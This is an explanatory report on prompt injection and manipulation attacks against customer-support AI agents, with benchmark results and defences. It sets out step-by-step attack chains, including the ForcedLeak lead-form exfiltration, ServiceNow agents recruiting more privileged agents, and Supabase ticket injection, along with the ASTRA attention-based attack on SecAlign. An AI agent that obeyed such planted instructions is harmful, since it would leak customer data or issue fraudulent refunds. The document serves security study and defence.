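An attacker can spread a request over a conversation so that no single message looks like a violation. In the Crescendo method, the attacker starts with a harmless related topic and builds each step on the agent's previous answer. In the foot-in-the-door method, the attacker gets the agent to agree to small requests that lead up to the forbidden one. Attackers usually want a chatbot to write text its developer trained it not to produce, but with a support agent they more often want an action that the operator's policy forbids, such as a refund to an account that shouldn't receive it.

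*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods in a simulated shop with a written policy, a database and 33 tools. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer, without access to the policy or the tools. The researchers wrote 17 attack scenarios and made nine versions of each by changing details such as names and order numbers, for 153 attacks per method. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which the policy allows only with prior approval.

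The researchers' own method gives the customer a story for each scenario and a list of tactics to work through as the agent resists. The tactics include urgency, a claim that an employee already approved the request, and a demand for a manager. In another test, the customer first asked for something legitimate and unrelated, such as adding a registered pickup person to an order, and then began the attack in the same conversation. The table gives the percentage of conversations that the agent failed.

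| Agent's model | No set strategy | Crescendo | Foot in the door | Tailored story | Tailored story after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3 | 20.9 | 24.3 | 33.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 36.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 42.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8 | 25.5 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 63.9 |
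| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Average | 20.5 | 20.3 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 56.3 |

Gradual escalation alone, as in Crescendo, did no better on average than a customer who had the same facts but no set strategy. A story fitted to the scenario nearly doubled the failure rate, and making an honest request first added another 17 percentage points. The tests with an honest request used a larger set of 353 task pairs, but the increase is about the same when every scenario counts equally.

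The honest request might raise the failure rate only because it makes the conversation longer or because the agent loses track of the policy, so the researchers tested both explanations. For Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate was 57.2% with the honest request and 39.9% in conversations of similar length without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, resending the whole policy just before the attack hardly changed the rate (50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it). Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the agent comes to trust the customer, which is a reasonable interpretation, although the tests don't show why the agent behaves this way.

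These percentages overstate how often the attacker won. At the end of many conversations, the customer gives up and asks for something the policy allows. An agent that resists the attack but then refuses this request also counts as a failure.

The simulated customer can distort the results too. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to play a manipulative customer, and the researchers discarded those runs. *FraudBench* (2026), a planned test of banking agents, uses the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano as the fraudulent caller because heavily safety-trained models often refuse the role. Those refusals would make the banking agents look safer than they are.

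Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried checking each proposed database change against the policy before it ran. This lowered the average failure rate for tailored stories from 39.3% to about 30%, whether fixed code or a second language model did the checking. The fixed code uses only the proposed action, the database and earlier tool results, so it misses violations that appear only in the conversation.

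### Encoded and split requests

An attacker can disguise a request by writing it in a code, breaking up its words with odd formatting, or translating it into a language that the model's safety training covered less well. The attack works only if the model can still understand the request. These disguises help against filters and trained refusals that react to recognisable wording, so they mostly target the developer's rules. In a related trick called payload splitting, the attacker divides a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking parts and asks the model to put them together.

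*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) compares such techniques in customer service, using 100 scripts across ten kinds of business and five models. The agents had no tools and gave one reply each. Two language models graded every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the attacker, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. After adjusting for the business, the model and the grader, Zhang estimates a success rate of 26.2% for payload splitting and 12.3% each for obfuscation and role-play. The lowest estimate, 10.2%, is for a group that Zhang describes as commands to override earlier instructions when explaining the method, but labels "prompt leakage" in the results.

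When the agents had no tools, an attacker could gain at most a promise in the company's name, such as an agreement to waive a fee. Success depended more on the business than on the technique. The attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support, 28% against a hotel front desk and 2% against a second-hand marketplace. These figures are rough because each business had only ten scripts.

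A newer model wasn't necessarily safer. GPT-5 had an adjusted rate of 22.5%, compared with 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were also the graders, so each graded its own replies, but the two agreed on the ranking of the techniques.

### Text found by search

A program can search for a working attack, much as in the search for email prefixes, except that the score measures how close the model comes to complying. Some searches produce strings of apparently meaningless characters, while others use a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary prose. A support chat provides the feedback such a search needs, although hundreds of failed attempts from one account should attract attention. The search needs only a measurable goal, so an attacker can use it against the developer's rules or the shop's, to get a refund or the system prompt.

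*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents by attacking them, covers six kinds of harm in customer service. Openly malicious requests succeeded only for financial fraud through refunds and store credit. Their success rate was 0% for the other five harms, which include disclosing personal data and abusing other customers' accounts. When the user typed optimised attacks, financial fraud succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. The researchers say fraud succeeds because honest and dishonest refunds use the same tool call, so the agent can't tell them apart without checking the policy's exact limits.

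Zhang uses "adversarial suffixes" in an unusual sense, to mean demands and constraints added to the end of a message to put pressure on the agent. These had a success rate of 19.3%.

### False facts and injected instructions

The strongest attack in the airline tests had a 70% success rate. The attacking program read the airline's policy, made up facts that would fit one of its exceptions, and listed the true facts that the customer shouldn't mention. The attack used no persona and no command to ignore the rules. To cancel a ticket, for example, the customer might claim to have bought insurance and give a medical reason, without mentioning that they booked the cheapest fare. When Nakash and colleagues removed the part of the program that made up the facts, the success rate fell to 46.6%. Removing the part that listed what to avoid lowered it only to 67.5%, so the made-up facts contributed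 more to the attack's success than the omissions did.

When a customer makes a false claim of fact, the agent still applies the company's policy, but to a situation that doesn't exist. A human clerk who believed the customer would do the same. An injected instruction is meant to change which rules the agent follows, for example by telling it to forget the refund limit. A human clerk would understand that instruction but not obey it.

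A competent clerk with the same records would look in the booking for the insurance, so an agent that takes the customer's word for it has made a mistake that the company can fix by requiring the lookup. A customer of the invented shop who falsely says that a lamp arrived cracked may fool the clerk too, so the shop needs the protections it would use with human staff, such as asking for a photograph. An injection detector can't help much in either case, because the message contains only instructions that an honest customer might also write.

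Agents often fail to check claims that they could check. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested 11 models on everyday tasks in which attackers impersonated people the agent had reason to trust. The agents could verify the person's identity through another channel, but they did so less than 32% of the time, and attackers breached all the models.

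A rule seems harder to get around when it requires one definite check. Nakash and colleagues also ran 30 shop tasks in which the agent had to authenticate the customer with a tool before doing anything sensitive. With GPT-4o as the attacker, single attempts succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5 70B, compared with 70% and 80% for the same attack on the airline tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so the check may not account for the whole difference. The attacker also knew the full policy, which is realistic for published refund terms but less so for internal approval rules.

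### Tickets and forms that wait for an employee

A malicious message can also take effect days after a customer submits it in a form or ticket. The company stores the text, and an employee later asks an assistant to read it. The assistant may then work with the employee's access, which is usually much wider than the customer's.

The known cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who report no success rates. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger.

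#### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reproduces the report by Noma Labs, whose researchers found the flaw:

1. An outsider fills in a Web-to-Lead form, which companies put on their websites to collect details of possible customers. The description field accepts 42,000 characters, and the attacker uses it for a numbered list of questions and requests.
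2. Salesforce stores the entry as a sales lead. It has no effect until an employee asks Agentforce about it.
3. The employee asks the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results.
4. One question asks for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The agent looks them up, and a further item makes it put them into the address of an image.
5. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one approved domain had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for $5. The request for the image delivered the email addresses to their server.

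The image worked as it had in EchoLeak. The agent caused the damage because it could search all the leads, though the employee had asked about only one. The employee's request, which the researchers wrote, also helped the attack considerably. It was to answer whatever the lead asked, so the agent could start following the attacker's list without leaving its task.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back control of the lapsed domain and stopped agents from sending output to addresses the customer hadn't approved.

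That fix blocked one way of sending data out, but attackers could still use a form to give the agent instructions. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later attack in which text in a public lead form made Agentforce email lead data out. Microsoft patched a similar flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in which text in a SharePoint form could make Copilot email customer data to an attacker.

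#### Agents that recruit other agents in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells help-desk software with a set of agents called Now Assist. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how a ticket could reach an agent with more power than the one that first read it:

1. A user who can open tickets, but can't read other people's, writes instructions into a ticket's description. They tell any agent reading the ticket to copy the description of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it can't do so itself.
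2. An administrator asks an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent can read and summarise tickets.
3. The platform looks for an agent that can do the extra work and finds one that can read, create and change records.
4. The second agent runs with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally have the access of whoever started the conversation. It copies the confidential text into the attacker's ticket.
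5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads it.

ServiceNow's own prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

The default settings made the recruiting possible, because agents published to the same channel automatically join one team and can find each other. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation, so customers have to fix the problem themselves. Costello recommends that a person approve every action that changes records or sends email, and that companies put powerful agents in separate teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but neither measure requires it.

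#### The Supabase ticket demonstration

In a demonstration by the company General Analysis, a developer uses an agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches a database from the provider Supabase through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. One ticket contains instructions to read private data and write it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it.

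*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) uses the case to illustrate what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The ticket system supplied all three. The agent used an account called service_role, which is exempt from the rules that restrict each user to certain rows of the database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP doesn't bypass those rules and that the agent had higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible, because the database enforced its rules correctly but they didn't apply to service_role.

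Supabase says it knows of no customer who lost data this way. It had already put warnings around query results telling the model not to follow commands in the results, and had experimented with using language models as classifiers. It acknowledges that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. A read-only mode would have prevented the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, but not from reading it.

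The company's main advice is never to connect agents to production data. Developers can follow this advice by working with a copy of the database with invented customers, but a support agent has to read the real tickets.

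## How well current language models resist injected instructions

A support agent has to read whatever customers send, so its model must read hostile text without obeying it. Developers train models to do this, but the results are uneven. On the most widely quoted recent test, the best models resist almost every individual attempt, while some models that a company can download and run itself usually follow the injected instructions if the attacker can retry a few times. Whether an encoder would resist better therefore depends first on which language model it would replace.

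### Training a model to rank instructions by source

OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions to follow when two sources conflict. An example for the invented shop might pair a system prompt that limits refunds to $50 with a customer's email that tells the agent to forget the limit, and the target output keeps to the limit. With enough varied examples, the model should learn to rank the operator's instructions above those in the email, even in situations outside its training.

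OpenAI keeps its implementation private, but *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) says it works on the same principles as StruQ and SecAlign, two published methods that the paper explains and then attacks.

StruQ uses reserved tokens to mark which part of the input is the instruction and which part is data. It starts with a model that hasn't yet had instruction training and trains it on clean and contaminated examples. In a clean example, the instruction might be to sort a message into one of the shop's four categories, the data an email about a double charge, and the target answer "billing". The contaminated version adds a sentence to the email asking for a poem, but the target answer stays the same. The model learns to treat a request in the data section as part of the material it is sorting. Once the model is in use, a filter deletes the reserved tokens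 from incoming text so that a customer can't fake the end of the data section.

SecAlign uses similar markers and the same kind of filter, but it starts from a model that already follows instructions and trains it on pairs of answers. For the email that asks for a poem, "billing" is the preferred answer and a poem is the rejected one. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises

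loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))])

where x is the input, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of "billing" while halving that of the poem, the loss falls to 0.63. StruQ only trains the model towards the right answer, whereas SecAlign also trains it away from obeying the email.

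StruQ and SecAlign both cut the success rate of known handwritten injections to nearly zero. Attacks found by automated search still succeed against StruQ about 60% of the time, but they almost never succeeded against SecAlign in the SecAlign paper's tests.

Developers now also train models to produce the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack OpenAI's other models, so that the company can fix weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI says its latest models had already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to measure further progress.

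### An attack that uses the model's weights

The search that SecAlign withstood, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds tokens to an injected instruction and changes them one at a time until the model is likely to produce the attacker's chosen output. In each round, it proposes replacement tokens using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input affects the output. It then runs the model on a sample of these replacements and keeps the best one.

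Pandya and colleagues suspected that SecAlign had withstood only a weak search. On 50 test cases, they compared GCG, which uses gradients to propose token replacements, with a version that proposed them at random. The average difference was close to zero, so the gradients barely helped the search.

They replaced GCG's objective with one based on attention. Whenever a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads distributes weights over the tokens so far, and each head's weights add up to 1. If all the weight fell on the injected instruction, the model would behave as if it had received nothing else. The attack therefore minimises

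Σ wᵢ (1 − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of head i's attention that falls on the injected instruction and wᵢ is the importance of that head. The attack, which its inventors named ASTRA (it has nothing to do with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), has three steps:

1. Measure how strongly a small change in each head's attention affects the probability of the target output. Ignore the least sensitive 75% of heads and use the sensitivities of the others as weights.
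2. Place random tokens around the injected instruction, and replace them one at a time to lower the sum above. The published runs spent 350 rounds on this and tried 512 replacements per round.
3. Start from the best text found and run ordinary GCG for another 150 rounds.

The researchers tested the attack on SecAlign versions of two open models, with 40 test cases each. An attack succeeded if the model's output began with one fixed word. The table compares the attack with GCG, using the same number of added tokens and rounds.

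| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ did worse. With 20 added tokens, GCG alone succeeded in 28 of 40 cases against the Mistral model and 23 of 40 against the Llama model. ASTRA then succeeded in 10 of the remaining Mistral cases and 8 of the remaining Llama cases, bringing the totals to 38 and 31.

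Longer attacks succeeded more often, and an email has room for far more than 35 extra tokens. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. The 20-token attacks put all their extra tokens after the injected instruction, while the longer ones also put some before it, so the jump from 20% to 57.5% on Llama may be partly due to position.

The attacker in these tests had white-box access, meaning they knew the model's weights, the details of any filters, and the entire prompt around the injected text. Pandya and colleagues concede that knowing the full prompt is often unrealistic. They also did not test attacks whose output depends on what the model has read, such as copying a customer's address into a reply, which are the most dangerous kind for a support agent.

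The study didn't attack any hosted model. A customer who emails a shop that uses Claude or GPT can't compute the model's gradients or read its attention weights, so the percentages in the table don't apply there. But the study undermines the idea that this kind of training reliably separates instructions from data, since SecAlign's near-zero attack success rate rose when the attack used a better search. A shop that runs an open model on its own servers is more exposed, because the attacker can download the same model and only has to guess the prompt.

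### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Researchers usually compare agents and defences on shared test sets. Two of the best known are AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent working tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The user asks for an ordinary task, and one of the tools returns text with an injected goal, such as sending money to the attacker. Small programs check whether the agent made the tool calls the attacker needed and, where possible, whether the account or mailbox changed accordingly. AgentDojo also records how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

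InjecAgent is a simpler test that gives the agent a prepared tool response already containing the injection. The attacker's goal is either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool. For theft, the agent must both fetch the data and send it. The prepared responses make the test easy to run, but there is no live mailbox or account where researchers can observe the damage.

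The main weakness of such tests is that the attacks stay the same while models and defences improve. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SIEVE* that AgentDojo's injections differ mainly in how they frame the instruction, for example as a system message or an important message. The user has usually already specified the right action, so the malicious one stands out.

In support work, it is often harder to tell injected instructions from legitimate ones. Liang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The document contains the genuine account number and a request for an extra "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, and the details of both come from the same document. A newer test set, AgentLure, contains many cases in which the agent has to work out the right action from what it reads. The defence proposed by Liang and colleagues allowed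 0.34% of attacks to succeed on AgentDojo and 5.94% on AgentLure. They used different DeepSeek models for the two tests, which may explain part of the gap.

Defences stop far fewer attacks when the attacks are written specifically for them. He et al. tested defences that had done well against fixed attacks. When a program optimised the attack text against these defences, using a method adapted from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), they let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of attacks. He et al.'s own defence let through 6.6% with a Gemini 2.5 model. A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore only a minimum requirement for a new agent.

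### What developers report

Anthropic included injection tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which it publishes the model's safety results. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. The test, from the security company Gray Swan, measures indirect injection, and Anthropic reports how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

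| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | | 20.8% |

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly within the Claude Opus line. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Gray Swan may have changed the attacks between the two tests, so comparing the Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 figures gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

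Resistance to injection depends as much on the kind of work as on the model. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Neither test covered help-desk work, and a company that saw only the coding result would greatly overestimate the model's resistance.

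Safeguards account for much of the resistance in some products. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the model's successor, Opus 5, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own agent on the same model needs to find out which of those safeguards it gets.

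OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card gives a robustness score, in which higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. VentureBeat describes the card as covering only known attacks that arrive through connectors (links between the model and outside services). According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection for that newer model. If these are shares of attacks resisted, 2.87% of the indirect ones succeeded. Cross doesn't say how many attempts each attacker had. GPT-6 Sol is far behind Opus 5's 0.2% if it was one, but the two models are close if it was 15.

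The gap between direct and indirect injection is unwelcome for a help desk that works mainly by email.

### Competitions and independent tests

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so tests by others are a useful check. In public red-teaming competitions, people compete for prize money by trying to make anonymous models break their rules, and they can invent new attacks as they go. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 participants launched 1.8 million attacks in one such event in March and April 2025. More than 62,000 of the attacks (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every system failed at least once. When the organisers collected the most effective attacks into a test set, nearly all agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 tries.

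*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition on indirect injection, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which is harder than just hijacking it. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded, and success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so the study isn't fully independent of the companies whose models such tests rank.

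A competition's success rate per attempt averages over beginners, experts and failed experiments. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a November 2026 challenge in which only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. The challenge may have included jailbreaks as well as injections, but an average rate has the same limitation for both. A determined expert will succeed more often than the average participant, and most people who write to a help desk will succeed less often.

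The tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also has the most recent comparison of models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

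Argon's 2.3% may not be comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, because Gray Swan's list of changes refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark and the July figure may come from an earlier version. The gap between the best and worst models is too large for such a change to explain. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia came last, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

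An average over many kinds of agent can also hide a weakness that matters mainly for email. For example, forged mailbox faults succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in more than half of Wu and colleagues' trials. The newer models on Gray Swan's list may do better.

### What a low rate means when mail is cheap

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, an attacker who sends a thousand hostile emails can expect two to succeed on average. Sending them costs almost nothing, and spreading them over a month would add only about 33 emails a day to the 10,000 the shop already receives daily. The attacker could also send one email to each of a thousand shops with similar agents.

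The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

if the attempts are independent. At 0.2% this gives 3% for 15 emails, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. The measured rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%, so the formula overestimates the risk somewhat. The difference grows with more attempts. For Opus 4.5, independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, while the test measured 33.6% and 63%.

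These numbers fit a simple model in which attacks never succeed in 37% of the test scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. This gives an average success rate of 4.7% for one attempt. The chance of at least one success is 63% × (1 − 0.925^10), or about 34%, after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them require some scenarios to be much more vulnerable than average.

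The average rate can overstate or understate the shop's risk. If its refund task is one of the strong scenarios, thousands of emails may achieve nothing. If it is one of the weak ones, with the 7.5% success rate in this example, an attacker needs about 13 emails on average to find a wording that works. That counts as one success in the test sets, but he can use the wording again at the same shop and try it on others.

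The calculation also assumes that the attacker's emails are as good as the ones in the test. Gray Swan collects attacks from its prize competitions, so a crude mass mailing would succeed less often. The rate also does not measure the damage. Two wrongful refunds of $50 in a month are a minor loss for a shop of this size, but two replies containing other customers' records would be a data breach.

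## What changes when a classifier reads the message instead

An encoder that returns only billing, technical, cancellation or spam can't send mail or reveal a record, whatever the email contains. This is the best argument for using an encoder for triage. A fine-tuned encoder also isn't trained to follow instructions, so an attacker can't exploit a tendency to obey them. But the sender writes the text that the encoder classifies, and can influence the label without giving any instructions.

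Some of that influence is legitimate, since a customer who asks to close an account should get the cancellation label. The influence becomes an attack when the label records a judgement the shop wants to make itself, such as whether a message is spam or a refund is due.

### How added text changes the scores

The encoder scores label k from the message's vector h as

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

with weights w_k and a constant b_k for that label. If added text changes h by Δh, the score changes by w_k · Δh, so the attacker needs text that raises the score of his label by more than it raises the others.

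In a simplified, invented example, the sender of an email about a double charge adds text that raises the cancellation score by 3.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Label | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 3 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Technical | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Spam | −1 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.01 |

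Any rise above 3 changes the label. The shop could stop this attack by refusing to act automatically on a probability below 0.80, but a rise of 4.6 would produce a probability of 0.81 and get past that rule.

A high probability doesn't show that a label is hard to change. If every score in the table were four times as large, billing would start at 0.9997, but the same added text would still switch the label to cancellation, with a probability of 0.88. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled encoders' scores this way in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Programs that search for adversarial edits then failed more often, because the probabilities were nearly constant and gave little guidance about which edits helped. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers corrected the scale.

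The gap between the top two options seems to matter for typed decision models as well. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) rebuilt 510 InjecAgent cases so that TypeSafe's model Jev had to choose among three actions, one of them the attacker's, and then searched for more effective attack wording. Successful attacks tended to come from cases where Jev's original choice had only a small lead, or where the attacker had written most of the tool result. Only one attack succeeded among the 468 cases with a large lead and an injection inside a longer result. This is only suggestive for the shop, because Wu and Lim looked for these patterns after running the attacks and Jev may not be an encoder. But a customer writes the whole of a support email, so the shop is closer to the more vulnerable cases.

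### Features, evidence and orders

Suppose the sender of the double-charge email adds a sentence claiming that staff have already filed the message under cancellation. The sentence could change the answer of a fine-tuned encoder, a zero-shot NLI encoder or a language model, but it would work differently in each.

#### In a fine-tuned encoder

Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder to the features that appeared with each label in the shop's old mail. The word "cancellation" probably appeared in many messages that staff labelled as cancellations, so it is likely to raise that label's score. The claim about staff adds nothing unless similar phrases also appeared with one label. A command to ignore earlier instructions has nothing to override, because the encoder's input contains only the email. The command's words can still shift the scores, but the attacker may not be able to predict in which direction.

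Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested how far encoders depend on surface features. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference in which the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). Because a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a feature while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. This confirmed nine of ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

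On sentiment classification, the same method found no feature that the models exploited. How much an encoder depends on surface features therefore varies with the task and the model, so the shop would have to test its own classifier. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers removed features, whereas an attacker would add them.

#### In a zero-shot NLI encoder

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed the entailment approach, in which the email is the premise and a label sentence such as "this message is about a cancellation" is the hypothesis. A false claim in the email counts as evidence because the task doesn't require the model to check whether the premise is true. A careful person given the same question might also conclude that an email filed under cancellation is about a cancellation.

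Shared wording can raise the score further. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) measures word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise:

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h and p are the sets of words in the hypothesis and the premise. An email containing only "I was charged twice for a lamp" shares one word, "a", with the six-word hypothesis above, so the overlap is 0.17. If the sender adds the hypothesis to the email, the overlap rises to 1. Overlap between the two sentences was among the features that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed. *LIME* (2022) likewise describes entailment classifiers as heavily dependent on lexical patterns, with performance that varies widely between subject areas. An outsider who doesn't know the shop's exact label sentences can still guess the obvious words in them.

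#### In a language model

A language model can treat the added sentence as evidence or as an order. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) draws a related distinction between prompt injection and data injection. In this case, the claim that staff have filed the message is false data, while a demand to answer "cancellation" is an order that competes with the shop's instructions.

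False information often works better than an explicit command. Yao and colleagues tested five systems, and on four of them a short fake note about an editors' decision changed the answer more often than a command to ignore all instructions and be completely certain. The gap was largest on the typed decision model gpt-6-luna and the language model Kimi-K3. Wu and Lim saw a similar effect in Jev, where adding a phrase about ignoring previous instructions lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.032. Training against familiar injections could explain these results, but neither study tested that.

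Injected instructions still have some effect. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues injected an instruction to return a particular probability for the attacker's label. On gpt-6-luna and both general language models, the returned probability rose with the requested one. A claim about an article's topic gives no reason to prefer one number over another, so this looks more like following an instruction than misjudging the evidence.

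Renaming the labels might help if a model merely repeated the label an attacker named. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested renaming on language models that classified reviews. The prompt's examples used words such as "good" and "bad" in place of "positive" and "negative", and the program translated the answers back. Under a fixed attack that asked for the wrong class, at least one pair of new names improved accuracy in seven of nine configurations, but average accuracy across the sentiment-related names improved in only three. A model can translate the attacker's request into the new names, and an attacker who learns them can use them directly.

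In all these cases the model returns one of the allowed labels, so a program that rejects any other output doesn't detect the attack.

### What the program does with the label

Suppose an attacker sends the shop 1,000 emails and 100 of them get the label he wants. If the label only selects a queue, a clerk might need two minutes to move each message to the right one, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in all. If the shop has added a "refund due" label that triggers an automatic $50 payment, the same 100 errors cost $5,000. The classifier is equally easy to fool in both cases, and the harm differs only because of what the surrounding program does with the label.

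Limiting the classifier to a list of labels is therefore only as safe as the most harmful action a label can trigger. The shop could require a second condition for refunds that an email can't change, such as two payments for the same order in its payment records. The label would then start a check, and a false claim of a double charge would fail it. Where no such record exists, a person should review the claim before the shop sends money.

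Requiring high confidence is a weaker safeguard. Yao and colleagues cite a test in which a program acted only on answers with at least 0.8 confidence, and 13.8% of attacked requests still led to a wrong automatic action. The model had answered the test questions correctly and confidently before the attack.

### Putting the same limit on a language model

The shop can also limit a language model to four labels. It can read the probabilities of the answer letters, or use the structured-output feature that most providers offer, which forces the answer into a given format. In either case, the program gives the model no tools and passes on only the label, so a hostile email can't make the model send mail or reveal a record.

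Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built agents on this principle. One model reads the untrusted text and can return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. A second model takes the actions and sees only those values. In their calendar agent the steps are:

1. The agent emails someone to propose a meeting.
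2. The first model reads the reply and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from preset one-hour slots.
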